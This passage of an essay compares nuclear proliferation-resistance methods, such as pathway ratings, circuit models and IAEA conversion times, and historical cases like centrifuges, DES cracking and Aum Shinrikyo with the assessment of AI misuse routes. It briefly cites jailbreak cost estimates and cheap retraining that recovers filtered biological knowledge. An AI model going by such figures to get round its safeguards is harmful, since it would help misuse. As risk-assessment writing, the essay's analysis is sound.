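Analysts can't examine every pathway. They may drop one that is obviously not credible or that adds nothing to the evaluation, but only "after proper justification and documentation". They may also use one pathway to represent several similar ones. High cost is not a listed reason for dropping a pathway. An expensive or slow pathway usually stays in the comparison, with a rating of "high" or "very high" for cost or time.

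If an AI developer followed the same rule, it couldn't dismiss a million-dollar route by writing that few attackers could afford it. It would have to record which actors it considered, how much it thought they could spend, and why it thought the others didn't matter. A reviewer could then find the mistake if, for example, the developer had considered individuals but not organisations.

### Comparing pathways without a total score

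The forum doesn't combine the six measures into one number. That would require weighting them, for example by counting detection as twice as important as cost, and the weights would be guesses about a particular state's priorities. Analysts aren't even supposed to assume that a state badly wants to avoid detection unless the threat description includes this.

Analysts compare pathways in pairs. A pathway ranks below another if the other is at least as attractive to the state on every measure and more attractive on at least one. The pathways that rank below no other form the *efficient frontier*, and analysts can't rank those against each other without deciding how much each measure matters relative to the others.

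The forum's report includes an illustrative table of four pathways. The entries below for the first three are from that table:

| | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 | Pathway 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Low | Very low |
| Cost | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Time | Very low | Low | High to very high |
| Material type | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Detection probability | Very low | Very low to low | Medium to high |
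| Detection resource efficiency | Low | Low | Low to high |

Pathway 2 ranks below pathway 1 because it is slower, may be easier to detect, and has no compensating advantage. Pathway 3 takes more than ten years and is worse for the state on almost every measure, but it is technically easier than the others, so no other pathway beats it on every measure. A state with little expertise and a lot of patience might choose it.

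This suggests that an assessor has good reason to set aside a costly AI route if the same actor has another route to the same harm that is at least as cheap, quick, reliable and hard to detect. That reason no longer applies if a developer closes the other route, so the assessor should keep a record of the one set aside.

### Why an average gives the wrong answer

Policymakers often want one score for a whole nuclear system, which requires a rule for combining the scores of its routes. Averaging them can make a system appear much safer when a new route is added. Suppose a higher score means a harder route, and a system's only route is an easy one that scores 1. If a new plant opens a second route that scores 10, the average rises to 5.5, even though the state can still use the easy route.

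If the score is that of the weakest route, it stays at 1, which is right for a single actor that knows all its options and will choose the easiest.

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) modelled proliferation as an electrical circuit in *Model Development for Quantitative Evaluation of Proliferation Resistance of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2000). The voltage represents a state's motivation, each barrier is a resistance, and the current, which is the voltage divided by the total resistance, represents the risk. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2000) also published the model in a journal, as *Electrical circuit model for quantifying the proliferation resistance of nuclear fuel cycles*.

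Barriers on the same route are in series, like resistors one after another on a wire, because the state has to overcome all of them. Their resistances add:

R = R₁ + R₂ + …

Different routes are in parallel, because the state can succeed by any one of them. Their combined resistance is

1 ÷ R = 1 ÷ R₁ + 1 ÷ R₂ + …

If two routes have resistances of 1 and 10, their combined resistance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Adding the harder route to the easier one therefore lowers the resistance slightly and raises the risk by a tenth.

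| Routes in the system | Average | Weakest route | Parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scoring 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One scoring 1 and one scoring 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Two scoring 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten scoring 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Only the average makes adding a hard route look like an improvement. The other two rules differ most in the last row, where the circuit rule gives ten hard routes the same combined danger score as one easy route. That may be reasonable if many actors are each suited to a different route, since their successes add up. It makes less sense for a single state that can afford to try only one route.

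The circuit rule also requires scores that are proportional to difficulty, so that a route scoring 10 is ten times as hard as one scoring 1. Expert ratings are seldom proportional in this way. If 10 just means "very hard", the figure of 0.91 has no exact meaning, although the rule still correctly shows whether difficulty rises or falls. The weakest-route rule is more robust because it only requires the routes to be ranked.

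The same mistake is easy to make with AI. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four leading models average more than $7,000, but an attacker who can use any of the four needs to spend only $58. Adding another model that cost $50,000 to jailbreak would raise the average without changing what the attacker has to spend.

KAERI's model includes motivation, which the forum leaves out, and this can change the ranking. In one test, direct disposal of spent fuel in a state strongly inclined to build weapons scored as riskier than reprocessing in a state with little inclination. KAERI assumed that having more sensitive facilities doesn't make a state want a weapon more, noting that Japan, Canada and Germany had long had such facilities without building one. That assumption is doubtful for the lone attackers in Righetti's model, where better odds of success lead more people to try.

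### Conversion times and inspections

The IAEA has a more direct way of dealing with slow routes, which is to inspect them less often. It estimates a *conversion time* for each kind of nuclear material, meaning how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. It then uses these estimates to decide how quickly it should be able to detect that some is missing. The Generation IV International Forum reproduces figures from the agency's 2001 glossary:

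| Material | Estimated conversion time | Time between verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in irradiated material, such as spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | About 1 year | 1 year |

The agency checks material that takes a year to convert about a twelfth as often as metal that takes a week. Checking a slow route less often is much easier to defend than ignoring it.

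Inspections aren't always frequent enough to give a warning in time. A state could convert metal within ten days of one inspection and have up to three weeks left before the next. Between visits, the agency relies partly on seals, cameras and sensors, and inspectors can visit more often when something looks wrong.

Conversion times can change with technology. KAERI cites a 1980 finding that rearranging an enrichment plant to make weapons-usable uranium would take many months or years if the plant used gaseous diffusion, an older process, but only weeks if it used centrifuges. An inspection interval suited to a gaseous diffusion plant would be far too long for a centrifuge plant.

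Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that don't have nuclear weapons, safeguards on nuclear material can end once the agency determines that the material has become "practicably irrecoverable". The word "practicably" means that cost and effort can count, since recovery can be physically possible but impractical. But being expensive to recover is far from enough. Spent fuel stays under safeguards even though converting it can take months and requires a specialised plant.

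An assessor could apply the same standard to AI. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological knowledge out of their models, but the retraining they tested needed only about $40 of computing power, so it would be hard to call that knowledge practicably irrecoverable.

### Judgements hidden in the scores

The main criticism of these methods is that they make opinions look like measurements. The US National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) reviewed six methods, including the forum's, and found that each relied on experts to choose the scores. Once analysts have combined those scores into an overall rating, a reader may mistake the method for an objective model or simulation.

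Assessors' opinions can affect the result through the weights they choose. In an invented example, design A scores 9 for detection and 3 for time, and design B scores 5 and 8. If detection has a weight of 0.7 and time 0.3, A scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.9. If the weights are reversed, B scores higher, 7.1 to 4.8. A policymaker who sees only the totals can't tell that the choice of weights decided the result.

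Figures that look technical can depend on judgement too. Some analysts treat nuclear material as self-protecting against theft once its radiation reaches 100 rem an hour at one metre. According to the committee, other experts think the threshold should be 500 rem an hour.

Related inputs can also give one feature extra weight in a score by accident, as Saltiel, Cleary and colleagues warn in *Testing and Assessment of Inputs for Proliferation Risk Assessment Tools*. Their own list of inputs includes the mass, volume and number of items that a state would have to divert, and all three could be high simply because the material is bulky.

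The committee also found that none of the six methods came with an explanation of how the analysts had selected experts, and most lacked a description of how they had collected the experts' opinions. Some analysts used questionnaires, which the committee considered a poor way to collect opinions because experts can't challenge one another's reasoning. Few of the studies tested how much the results would change under different assumptions. The results also go out of date as details of a plant and its host state change.

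The committee found little sign that decision-makers used the methods. When it asked for examples of the methods influencing US policy, it received two, both involving the forum's method. One was an assessment of future fuel cycles that didn't identify a preferred option. The other compared two ways of recycling spent fuel, pyroprocessing and an older process, with not recycling it, and found almost no difference in proliferation resistance between the two processes. US officials used this finding as part of their justification for changing policy towards South Korea's plans, and South Korea disputed it.

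Some of this criticism applies less to the forum's method than to the others. The forum rejects weights and a single total, and the committee acknowledged that none of the methods has to produce a total. In its 2011 revision, the forum added guidance on consulting experts, and it tells analysts to publish their assumptions and uncertainties. The committee thought the new guidance on experts was insufficient, partly because analysts still collected opinions with a survey form.

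In their account of the trial on the imaginary reactor site, the method's developers, Bari and colleagues, call the role of experts essential and say that the chance of detection is especially hard to estimate by qualitative analysis. They argue that even a rough analysis is useful early in a design, when the plant is still easy to change. Saltiel and colleagues say that what people learn while applying a method matters more than the final number. The committee partly agreed. It thought that the methods, if carried out well, could help analysts consider more possibilities and see where safeguards would do the most good.

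That seems a fair defence of using the method to improve a design, but a weaker one of using it to approve a design. An engineer who learns which pathway is easiest can make it harder even if the ratings are rough, but an official deciding whether a plant is safe enough needs to know how far the ratings could be wrong. *Assessing the Proliferation Resistance of Innovative Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Bari, Roglans and colleagues, 2003) gives an example of two designs whose scores clearly differ until the analyst adds the uncertainty, after which the official can conclude only that one is "probably" better.

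The rating scales also separate some similar estimates and group some very different ones. On the forum's scale, a 24% chance of technical failure is "low" and a 26% chance is "medium", but a 74% chance is also "medium". Analysts can limit this problem by reporting the estimate and its range alongside the rating.

### The six measures on an AI route

All six measures have a rough equivalent for AI misuse.

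| Nuclear measure | Equivalent on an AI route |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the actor fails even with the model's help |
| Cost | Money, labour and computing power, as a share of the actor's budget |
| Time | Time from a stated starting point to a usable capability, including time lost to closed accounts |
| Fissile material type | How useful the resulting capability is, for example a written plan or an agent that reliably completes the attack |
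| Detection probability | Chance that a provider, a supplier or the police notice |
| Detection resource efficiency | How much legitimate use each hour of monitoring can cover |

Suppose retraining an open-weight model for attacks on hospitals would cost $150,000 and take nine months, a rate of $200,000 a year. For a ransom group with $1 million a year, that is 20% of its budget, which is "low" on the forum's scale. For someone with $50,000 a year, it is 400%, or "very high". The time is "low" for both. A single cost rating for the route would be wrong for at least one of them.

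Material type has the least obvious equivalent in AI, but it may be the measure that AI assessors most often neglect. Assessors who compare only cost and time could rate two routes as equal even when the resulting agents differ greatly in capability, with one breaking into one network in fifty and the other into half of them.

Detection resource efficiency is also worth borrowing, with some caution. A provider that needs an investigator for every thousand customers will have trouble watching a popular model closely. But the forum acknowledges that its measure can give a reactor a worse score for features that make it hard to misuse, such as fuel divided into a huge number of small pieces, which takes inspectors longer to count.

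### Where the comparison fails

A state needs more material for each additional nuclear weapon. The IAEA's *significant quantity*, a benchmark amount for its inspections, is 8 kilograms of plutonium. A modified AI model, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, so once one actor has paid to make it, others may not have to.

One state's success on a nuclear route doesn't usually give every other state the material it needs, but if somebody publishes a modified model, a route that scored 10 might score 1 for everyone by the next day. In the circuit model, the combined score for routes of 1 and 10 would then drop from 0.91 to 0.5. Under the weakest-route rule, it would stay at 1 because the other route already scored 1. If the hard route were the only one, the total would fall from 10 to 1.

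Nuclear knowledge can also be copied, so the contrast is only partial. The forum's list of threats includes stolen information and hidden copies of declared plants. But a state with a stolen design still has to build the plant, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it on rented chips.

AI also has no equivalent to counting nuclear material. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with what is physically there and call the difference *material unaccounted for*. This method is imprecise, and KAERI notes that the difference can exceed a significant quantity at plants that handle material in bulk. Still, it might reveal that plutonium was stolen. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

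Advanced chips are physical objects that an inspector could count. Counting them might help against a state that wanted to train a large model from scratch, but hardly at all against someone who needed one chip for nine hours to retrain a small model.

No inspectorate checks for AI misuse either. States that accept IAEA safeguards declare their nuclear material and let inspectors in, but no international agency has agreements to check what people do with AI models on private computers. Providers of hosted models can monitor their own customers. Police and suppliers may notice a laboratory or an unusual order, but they won't necessarily know that AI was involved.

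The lack of inspectors greatly affects how assessors should treat time and cost. The Generation IV International Forum observes that, on some pathways, technical difficulty, cost and time are weak barriers compared with the chance of detection. An actor with a four-year project would have to keep it hidden from inspectors who come every three months. Without inspections, those four years protect potential victims only if the actor gives up or the victims use the time to prepare.

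## What happened to routes that were judged too slow or too costly?

Assessors have been setting aside routes to dangerous capabilities as too slow or too costly since the first nuclear weapons, so we can now check some of their judgements. One of the earliest was about nuclear fuel that a state could turn back into weapons material only with a large plant and a lot of skill.

### Denatured fuel

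*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by the US government in March 1946, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international agency and leaving safer work to individual countries. To widen the safe category, it relied partly on *denaturing*, mixing the explosive form of uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but is much less suitable for a bomb, and ordinary chemistry can't separate the two forms.

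The drafters, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, knew that a state could reverse the process. They thought this would require considerable scientific and engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than the giant wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A state that seized the fuel from one power reactor might take two or three years to make a few weapons. They therefore considered such reactors safe with minimal supervision, but warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed".

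The first revision came twelve days later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its scientists, and the Department of State (1946) published their statement. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build the separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that denaturing some materials would make weapons much less effective but wouldn't rule them out.

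Much of the protection disappeared when the scientists considered a state that had done most of the work in advance, even though nobody had found a cheaper method in those twelve days.

In 1977, the US government disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The test is hard to reconcile with the idea that denaturing makes plutonium unusable in weapons. However, the government has not published the plutonium's exact composition, so people still argue about how far the result applies to fuel from ordinary power stations.

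A similar debate continues over uranium. In 2024, the physicist R. Scott Kemp and others argued that a state could conceivably make a weapon from uranium enriched to just under 20%, and that the civilian limit should fall to 10% or 12%. A reply, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024), finds their argument unconvincing in several respects.

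In *Proliferation Resistance*, a Los Alamos laboratory paper, Pilat (2009) observes that the hope of making civilian nuclear power resistant to misuse has repeatedly returned "with little practical consequence". He thinks most states could remove a barrier like denaturing, but that technical barriers may be much more effective against groups without a state's resources.

Removing the denaturant from uranium means separating its two forms, so the protection lasts only as long as separation is expensive. In the 1940s it was extremely expensive. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that wartime enrichment used about three times as much electricity as Detroit.

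### The abandoned centrifuge

The wartime project had also tried the gas centrifuge, a method that later proved far cheaper. It separates the two forms of uranium by spinning them as a gas. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1941 the method received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the process eventually adopted. Project leaders dropped the centrifuge in 1944 because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, the United States had little reason to reconsider it because diffusion worked.

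Scientists in the Soviet Union, including German and Austrian prisoners, returned to the centrifuge and solved its problems in the early 1950s. Wellerstein, summarising Kemp's historical research, writes that their solutions relied on engineering that mostly dated from around 1900. The centrifuge had therefore been feasible all along. The Americans had given all the work to one laboratory, and when its design failed they concluded that the method had failed.

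One of the prisoners, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1957 and later reproduced the work at the University of Virginia. The AEC then paid Union Carbide to study how the machine could affect the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and had run a set of linked machines.

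Union Carbide's analysts also estimated how many years other countries would need. The figures for 1960 come from the National Security Archive, and those for 1964 from a summary that the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) sent to the White House.

| Countries | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany and Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
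| Limited industry, such as Brazil and Israel | 6.5 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Probably impossible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 figures cover the time until a country has enough material for one weapon, but not the time needed to design it. After three years of experiments, the analysts expected countries working alone to take longer than they had first thought.

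Meanwhile, the expected cost was falling. For a highly industrial country that already had the blueprints, a plant making 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would cost $30.8 million to build and $4 million a year to run. A more advanced machine would reduce those figures to $13.85 million and $2.1 million, and cut the workforce from 309 to 153. That machine was only a projection in the 1964 study, but by late 1965 the AEC had experimental ones running at close to the projected speed.

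The AEC took the slow route seriously. It told the White House that a plant smaller than an acre should be easy to hide, stopped giving American companies its latest research, and persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their own work secret. It also scheduled a new estimate for 1966. But the secrecy came late, because Zippe's early reports from Virginia had been public and European scientists already knew how to build the centrifuge.

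We can roughly check the AEC's forecast for Pakistan. The AEC put Pakistan in the group with the least industry, which it estimated would need about nine years with foreign knowledge and equipment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s.

### Kemp's argument and the replies

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The design dates from the 1960s, and countries' industrial abilities have grown a great deal since. Kemp also thinks a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. If he is right, restricting exports can't prevent the spread of nuclear weapons for long, and governments should pay more attention to why states want them.

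Kemp's main evidence is centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 of them succeeded with a minimum of people and technical resources. Many or most developing countries could arguably match those resources today. Australia's programme, for example, began with two staff and had between three and six researchers in its first three years. In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

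That price fell surprisingly slowly. Consumer prices in the United States rose about 7.5-fold between 1965 and 2014, so the AEC's two plants would have cost about $230 million and $104 million in 2014 dollars. Each would have made 50 kilograms a year, twice what the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. The cost for each bomb's worth of annual capacity was therefore about $115 million or $52 million, against Kemp's $20 million. The comparison is crude, since the plants differ in size and Kemp's figure is a minimum, but it implies a fall of roughly 2–4% a year. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has probably fallen severalfold a year. Wider access to skills and machine tools probably did more than the falling price to bring the centrifuge within reach.

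Kemp accepts that export controls make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to follow other routes to a bomb, and he doesn't want to abolish them. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote a largely sympathetic response, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, in which he calls controls a hurdle rather than a barrier. By his count of Kemp's cases, 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants had no outside help. Jenkins gives much of the credit for restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them.

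Other scholars think that smuggling and help from foreign governments matter more than Kemp allows. The best-known weapons programmes partly support this view, since Pakistan started with stolen blueprints and Iran had Pakistani assistance. Some of the countries that succeeded without such help, such as Italy and Sweden, also had strong engineering industries. Kemp can reply that their centrifuge teams were small and used simple equipment. This answers the concern about equipment well but is less convincing about people, because six experienced engineers may be easier to find in Sweden than in a country that has never run a similar project.

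Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that states still have to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own institutions.

### Iraq's return to an old method

Iraq tried centrifuges too, but it put its largest effort into electromagnetic separation, which had supplied much of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had stopped using this method for large-scale enrichment soon after World War II because gaseous diffusion was far cheaper.

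The inefficiency mattered less to Iraq than it would have to a commercial producer. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor had damaged Iraq's hopes of a plutonium route, and the government was willing to spend heavily on an alternative. Much of the American research was public, and few export controls covered the equipment. Thousands of people worked on the wider nuclear programme, and early estimates put its total cost in the billions of dollars.

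United Nations inspectors uncovered the electromagnetic programme in the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War. Jay Davis and David Kay, who took part in the inspections, described it as a surprise in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). The usual explanation is that foreign analysts were watching for modern methods and didn't expect anyone to revive an obsolete one.

That explanation is plausible, but the inspectors' surprise doesn't prove it. Analysts may have dismissed the method as too inefficient, never considered it, or considered it but failed to find the plants because Iraq hid them well. Only the first would mean they misjudged how much the inefficiency mattered. The case is therefore better evidence that a government will pursue an inefficient route than that assessors had ruled this one out.

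After almost a decade, Iraq's main electromagnetic plant had produced well under a kilogram of enriched uranium, at an average enrichment far below weapons grade. Bombing stopped the work in 1991, so we don't know whether a few more years would have been enough.

### A forecast for breaking encryption

Encryption provides a much cleaner test because researchers published estimates of what a code-breaking machine would cost before anyone publicly built one. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambled messages with a secret key of 56 binary digits, or bits. An attacker could find the key by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit would have doubled the work.

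In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (January 1996), Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and colleagues estimated how long attackers with different budgets would take to find an encryption key by trying every possible key. They considered both reprogrammable chips and chips made for the task.

| Attacker | Budget | Reprogrammable chips | Custom chips |
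|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $400 | 38 years | Not estimated |
| Small business | $10,000 | 18 months | Not estimated |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours |
| Large company | $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Not estimated | 12 seconds |

Blaze and colleagues also allowed for the falling price of computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a key needs one more bit every 18 months to stay equally safe, or about 14 more over twenty years. They therefore recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and at least 90 for information that had to stay secret for twenty years.

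US officials were less worried about DES. Some cited a 1997 contest in which volunteers linked thousands of ordinary computers and still needed months to find one key. But ordinary computers are poorly suited to the job, so the contest was weak evidence of what a determined attacker would have to spend. Relying on it was the same mistake as testing an AI model with weak elicitation and treating the result as the model's limit.

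In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced that it had built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000. The machine found a key in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky, since a search would take about four and a half days on average.

Blaze and colleagues were right that an organisation with a few hundred thousand dollars could break DES. But the machine that did it was tens of times slower than they had forecast for custom chips at that price, probably in part because a small team building a single machine couldn't match the speed and cost they had assumed. It was still faster than they had estimated for reprogrammable chips.

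Their forecast for the small business was more accurate. It implied that a search taking eighteen months in 1996 would take between five and six days ten years later, about a hundredth of the time. In 2006, researchers at two German universities built a machine from reprogrammable chips for about $10,000, and it found a DES key in just under nine days on average. The forecast was therefore off by less than a factor of two, which is very good over ten years.

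Most other routes are much harder to forecast than guessing a key, and laboratory work has none of the features that make key guessing predictable. Each guess takes a fixed amount of computing, and the attacker knows at once whether it worked. Wrong guesses cost almost nothing, nobody notices them if the attacker has a copy of the message, and buying twice as many chips halves the time. The forecasters needed only the price of a guess and the rate at which it was falling.

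### Money without results

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and laboratories. It began its biological work around 1990 and released biological material several times over the next few years, apparently without killing anyone. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed about twenty people.

The police didn't raid the cult's main sites until March 1995, so police interruption can't explain why its biological weapons efforts failed. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned former members for the think-tank study *Aum Shinrikyo*. They concluded that chemical weapons had been easier for the group than biological ones, and attributed much of the difficulty to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire by doing a task and can't fully write down.

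The cult's organisation made this worse because it drew mostly on its own members, and secrecy limited how much they could learn from outside specialists. Without a colleague who has done the procedure before, a small group can repeat a mistake for months that such a colleague might spot in minutes. People who fear disappointing their leader also have a reason not to report mistakes.

Libya's experience was similar, although it tried to buy a working method rather than develop one. It ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's smuggling network, in a deal reportedly worth around $100 million, five times Kemp's lowest estimate for a small plant. When Libya agreed to abandon its weapons programmes in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in boxes, and its engineers had assembled only small test groups of machines.

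Kemp attributes Libya's failure largely to its political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and thinks export controls can make such institutional weaknesses worse. Smugglers could supply parts, but Libya still needed people who could assemble thousands of machines, then diagnose and fix the ones that failed. Libya also ended the programme for political reasons, so we can't tell how far it would have got by 2013.

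The AEC's figures give a rough idea of how much time written knowledge can save. Knowing about American developments would have saved a highly industrial country three years and a less industrial one five, but the first would still have needed five years and the second seven. Blueprints reduced the research needed, but countries still had to do the construction. Zippe could contribute more because he had experience, which is harder to copy than documents.

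The trial of novices using mid-2025 AI models found no clear sign that the models supplied the skill missing for biological routes. Aum's failure supports treating the lack of that skill as a barrier for a small, isolated group. It is weaker evidence about a group that hires experienced specialists. A model that could watch an experiment and correct mistakes as they happened might also replace some of what the cult lacked.

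### What the cases can and cannot show

A single success shows that a route was viable for that actor at that time. The German machine, for example, showed that $10,000 was enough to break DES in 2006. Failures are weaker evidence about whether a route is viable. Money, equipment and about five years weren't enough for Aum, but that doesn't mean they would never be enough, and other events ended the attempts by Iraq and Libya.

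These cases don't show how often people take costly routes. Researchers write much more about surprises and dramatic failures than about routes that experts dismissed and nobody tried. In an invented example, assessors dismiss 200 routes as too costly, and four of them later succeed. If historians study all four successes and only six of the others, 40% of the published cases will be successes, although only 2% of the dismissed routes succeeded. Secrecy can bias the record the other way, since a state that quietly succeeds may never appear in it.

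Kemp's set of about twenty countries is broader than a handful of famous cases, but it includes only countries that tried to build centrifuges, so it can't show what share of all countries would try, or how many would succeed if they did. Kemp also emphasises that most of the countries able to make weapons material did not go on to make weapons. Jenkins counts only nine states known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well before they had a weapon.

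A better sample would start with the forecast and follow every actor in it, including those that did nothing. The AEC's 1965 summary allows a small version of this because it names twelve countries as examples of the three levels of industry: West Germany, Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands, Italy, Brazil, Israel, India, Yugoslavia, Egypt, Peru and Pakistan. Three of them now have nuclear weapons. Israel and India built their first ones with plutonium, so only Pakistan built its first bomb by the centrifuge route. An assessor couldn't apply this rate of one in twelve elsewhere, because the AEC chose the countries to illustrate industrial ability, and several had allies or treaties that gave them little reason to want a bomb.
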